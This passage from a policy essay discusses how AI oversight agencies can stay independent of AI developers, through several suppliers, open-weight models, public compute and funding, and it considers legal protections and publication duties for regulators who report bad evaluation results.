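The simplest precaution is to use several suppliers. An agency can keep a second company's model tested and ready, and avoid using any company's model to judge that company. In the earlier example, an agency whose tool makes officials 1.5 times as productive loses 8.3% of a year's output if the tool is unavailable for three months. If a standby model could take over after two weeks, the loss would be about 1.3%. The agency has to pay to test both models and repeat the tests when either changes.

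Using several suppliers protects an agency much less when the suppliers share an interest. If every frontier developer opposed a licensing law, for example, switching between them would not free the agency from pressure over that law. Their models may also share blind spots.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an agency more independence from the developer. The developer can't withdraw a copy that the agency already has or see how the agency uses it. That privacy matters when the agency is investigating the developer. But these models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and a government may distrust a model from a rival country. The original training also continues to shape the model's behaviour, although an agency with the right experts can study and retrain the model.

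The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic offers a middle way. The Pentagon had fixed copies of a leading closed model, and the evidence in the California case indicates that the supplier could neither monitor nor alter them. An overseer could ask for the same arrangement, but it would still need the supplier's agreement to get the next version. If AI keeps improving quickly, this dependence could become a serious problem within months.

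Agencies also need somewhere to run their own copies. AISI has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, which makes it less dependent on companies than its lack of legal power might suggest. Buying its own computers would be wasteful for a small agency, so a shared public facility makes more sense. The facility would need to guarantee time for urgent tests, which would leave some of its capacity idle in quiet periods.

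If an overseer accepts credits from AI companies, it should at least publish the terms and plan for when the credits run out. Ministers could require that it have enough public money to continue essential work without them. This would cost the government more than relying on the credits, but it would find out early whether it could afford the work.

### Protecting overseers from politicians

In the United States, a fixed term alone would probably do little to protect the head of an AI regulator who reports bad news. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to stop a president from dismissing that person before the term ended.

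Requiring the president to explain a dismissal is a weaker alternative, and it has a poor record. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who audits a department from within. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge later found that this broke the law but did not reinstate them.

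Fixed terms protect overseers more strongly in some other legal systems. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. That protection doesn't extend to the AI Office, whose staff work for the Commission. A fixed term also doesn't prevent a director from resigning or require a government to fill an empty post.

A duty to publish looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on one person staying in the job. Congress could require CAISSI to release a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The full report could go to a congressional committee, along with the reasons for any delay. A government determined to hide bad results could still order fewer tests. It could also make the summaries vague, but committee members could compare them with the full reports.

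The main drawback of publishing test results is that companies might stop volunteering unreleased models to CAISI or AISI for fear of an unfavourable report. Publishing after release, when competitors can test the model anyway, would reduce that fear, but the public would learn about problems later. A legal right of access would mostly solve this problem, because companies could no longer avoid publicity by refusing the test.
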